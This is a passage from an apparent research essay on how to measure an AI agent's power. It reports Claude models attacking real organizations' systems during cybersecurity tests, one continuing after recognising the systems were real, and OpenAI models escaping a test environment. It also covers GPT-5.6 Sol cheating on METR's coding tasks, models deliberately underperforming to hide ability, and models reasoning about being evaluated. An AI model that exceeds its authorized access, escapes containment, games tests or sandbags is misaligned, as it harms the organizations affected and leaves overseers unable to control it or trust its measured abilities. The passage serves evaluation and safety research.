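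### Models that misjudged their surroundings

An agent can also be wrong about where it is. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment, they did have access. Anthropic describes how each model interpreted what it found:

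- **Claude Opus 4.7**, in four runs against one organization, eventually recognized that the system was real. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of them.
- **Claude Mythos 5** considered that it might be on the real internet, and noted that its actions would then be wrong. It concluded that it was in a simulation and never revisited that conclusion. Its actions affected 15 real systems.
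- **An internal research model** assumed for most of its run that the systems were simulated. It later concluded that its target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

The agent that thought its live credentials were for testing saw no use for them, but the Claude models used their access because they thought it was part of the exercise. Informed power would include such access, but believed power might not. If the auxiliary goals concern the real world, an agent that thinks a company's server is just part of an exercise will expect no gain from controlling it.

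Opus 4.7 worked out that the system was real and carried on, so a correct belief may not be enough to restrain an agent. Its objective must also give it a reason to stop.

Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was the second major AI company to make such a disclosure that month. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, while the Claude models used a connection that was already open. The flaw is a real example of a problem with full-information power, which would have counted a plan to use the flaw before anyone knew it existed.

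The testers had false beliefs too. The earliest Claude incidents date from April, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection until July. If they had calculated a penalty from their own description of the environment, they would have assumed that the models could reach nothing outside it.

### How testers' choices affect the measurement

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts an attempt as cheating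 if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

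Which figure best reflects the model's power depends on the goal. Exploiting a bug in the scoring program achieves a high score but doesn't produce working software, although a model that cheated might have been able to do the work honestly. A measure of power should also include the ability to find weaknesses in one's surroundings, even where a measure of programming skill should not. METR adds that its prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often models cheat. To judge what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its leading competitors.

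Safeguards can also give the same model less power in public use than in a test. The Claude models that reached real organizations ran without the protections that Anthropic puts on its public models, and Anthropic says those protections would have blocked the models' actions.

A model might also do badly on purpose to hide its ability. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model aiming for a particular score has to know which questions it could answer. Suppose a model wants to score 40% and thinks it could score 80%, so it deliberately fails half the questions. If its true ability is 50%, it will score about 25%. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough for testers to notice. Models that judge their own abilities more accurately would make believed power a more accurate measure, but they could also hide those abilities more precisely.

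### What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs

Testers could instead try to infer an agent's beliefs from its behavior. Bellot and colleagues describe this problem with two causal models, one of the real environment and one inside the agent. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on the others, and therefore what would happen if someone changed one. The agent chooses whatever is best according to its internal model, and its beliefs are the probabilities that model implies. Observers see only the agent's circumstances, its decisions and the results.

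An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its internal model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. Being grounded doesn't determine what the agent expects after the environment changes. An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if observers can rule out at least one decision under every internal model that fits its past behaviour, and *strongly predictable* if they can rule out all but one.

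Their medical AI system shows how much the past fixes. In the environment it knows, 40% of patients have the blood pressure that the second drug will give everyone. Treatment B works for all of those patients and treatment A for half. What the system believes about the other 60%, once the drug has changed their blood pressure, is open:

1. In the worst case for B, the system believes that B fails for all of the other 60% and A works for all of them. It then expects B to work for 40% of patients and A for 80%.
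2. In the best case for B, it believes the reverse, and expects B to work for everyone and A for 20%.

Both beliefs fit everything the system has done, so observers can't rule out either treatment. If more than two thirds of the original patients had had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, B would have been better in both cases and observers could have ruled out A.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allow the internal model to be slightly wrong even about familiar patients, B's worst case goes from 40 points behind to 55. If the system pursues a goal that usually but not always matches the patients' health, B could be up to 64 points behind in their example. If observers know nothing about how its goal relates to the one they can measure, they can't predict its choice at all. They also can't rule out any decision when the agent learns that something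 has changed but not how. Watching the agent in several environments can narrow the range.

Testers can get some of the missing observations by giving an agent unusual access in a test. But the agent may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model both attacked real systems that they thought were simulated. When they concluded that the systems were real, one continued and the other stopped. An observer could not have predicted which model would stop from their earlier attacks alone.

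### What the evidence implies for each target

To measure believed power, designers can ask an agent for estimates, which have some connection to its choices. But the estimates are usually too high and don't separate what the agent can do from what it can't very well. Designers could correct the average error. Kaddour and colleagues found that a standard statistical adjustment nearly eliminated it for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of finished work, but such an adjustment can't help a model tell good work from bad. It would also move the estimate away from what the agent believes and closer to informed power, while the agent's motives would still follow its uncorrected estimate.

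Success in tests is the closest existing measure of informed power because it records what an agent's own plans achieve. Testers still have to choose the goals, the number of attempts and how to score rule-breaking. Yang and colleagues offer an approach that takes fewer resources and doesn't rely on a model's descriptions of itself. They trained simple programs to predict, from a model's internal activity, how often it would answer a question correctly. For mathematics problems, these programs usually predicted success over repeated attempts better than the result of a single attempt did. However, they don't measure what the model believes it can do.

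Tests can only set a lower bound on full-information power, because repeated failure doesn't prove that no working plan exists. Qwen3.5-9B solved twice as many TBLite tasks in 32 attempts as in one, and further attempts could only add to the total.

None of these studies averaged an agent's prospects over a wide range of goals or compared them with and without a particular resource, so none measured power itself. In a direct test, researchers would ask an agent how well it could do at many goals, with and without a set of credentials, and then have it attempt those goals in both conditions. They would also need to repeat the questions with a penalty in force, because the models in these studies lost no reward for giving a high estimate.
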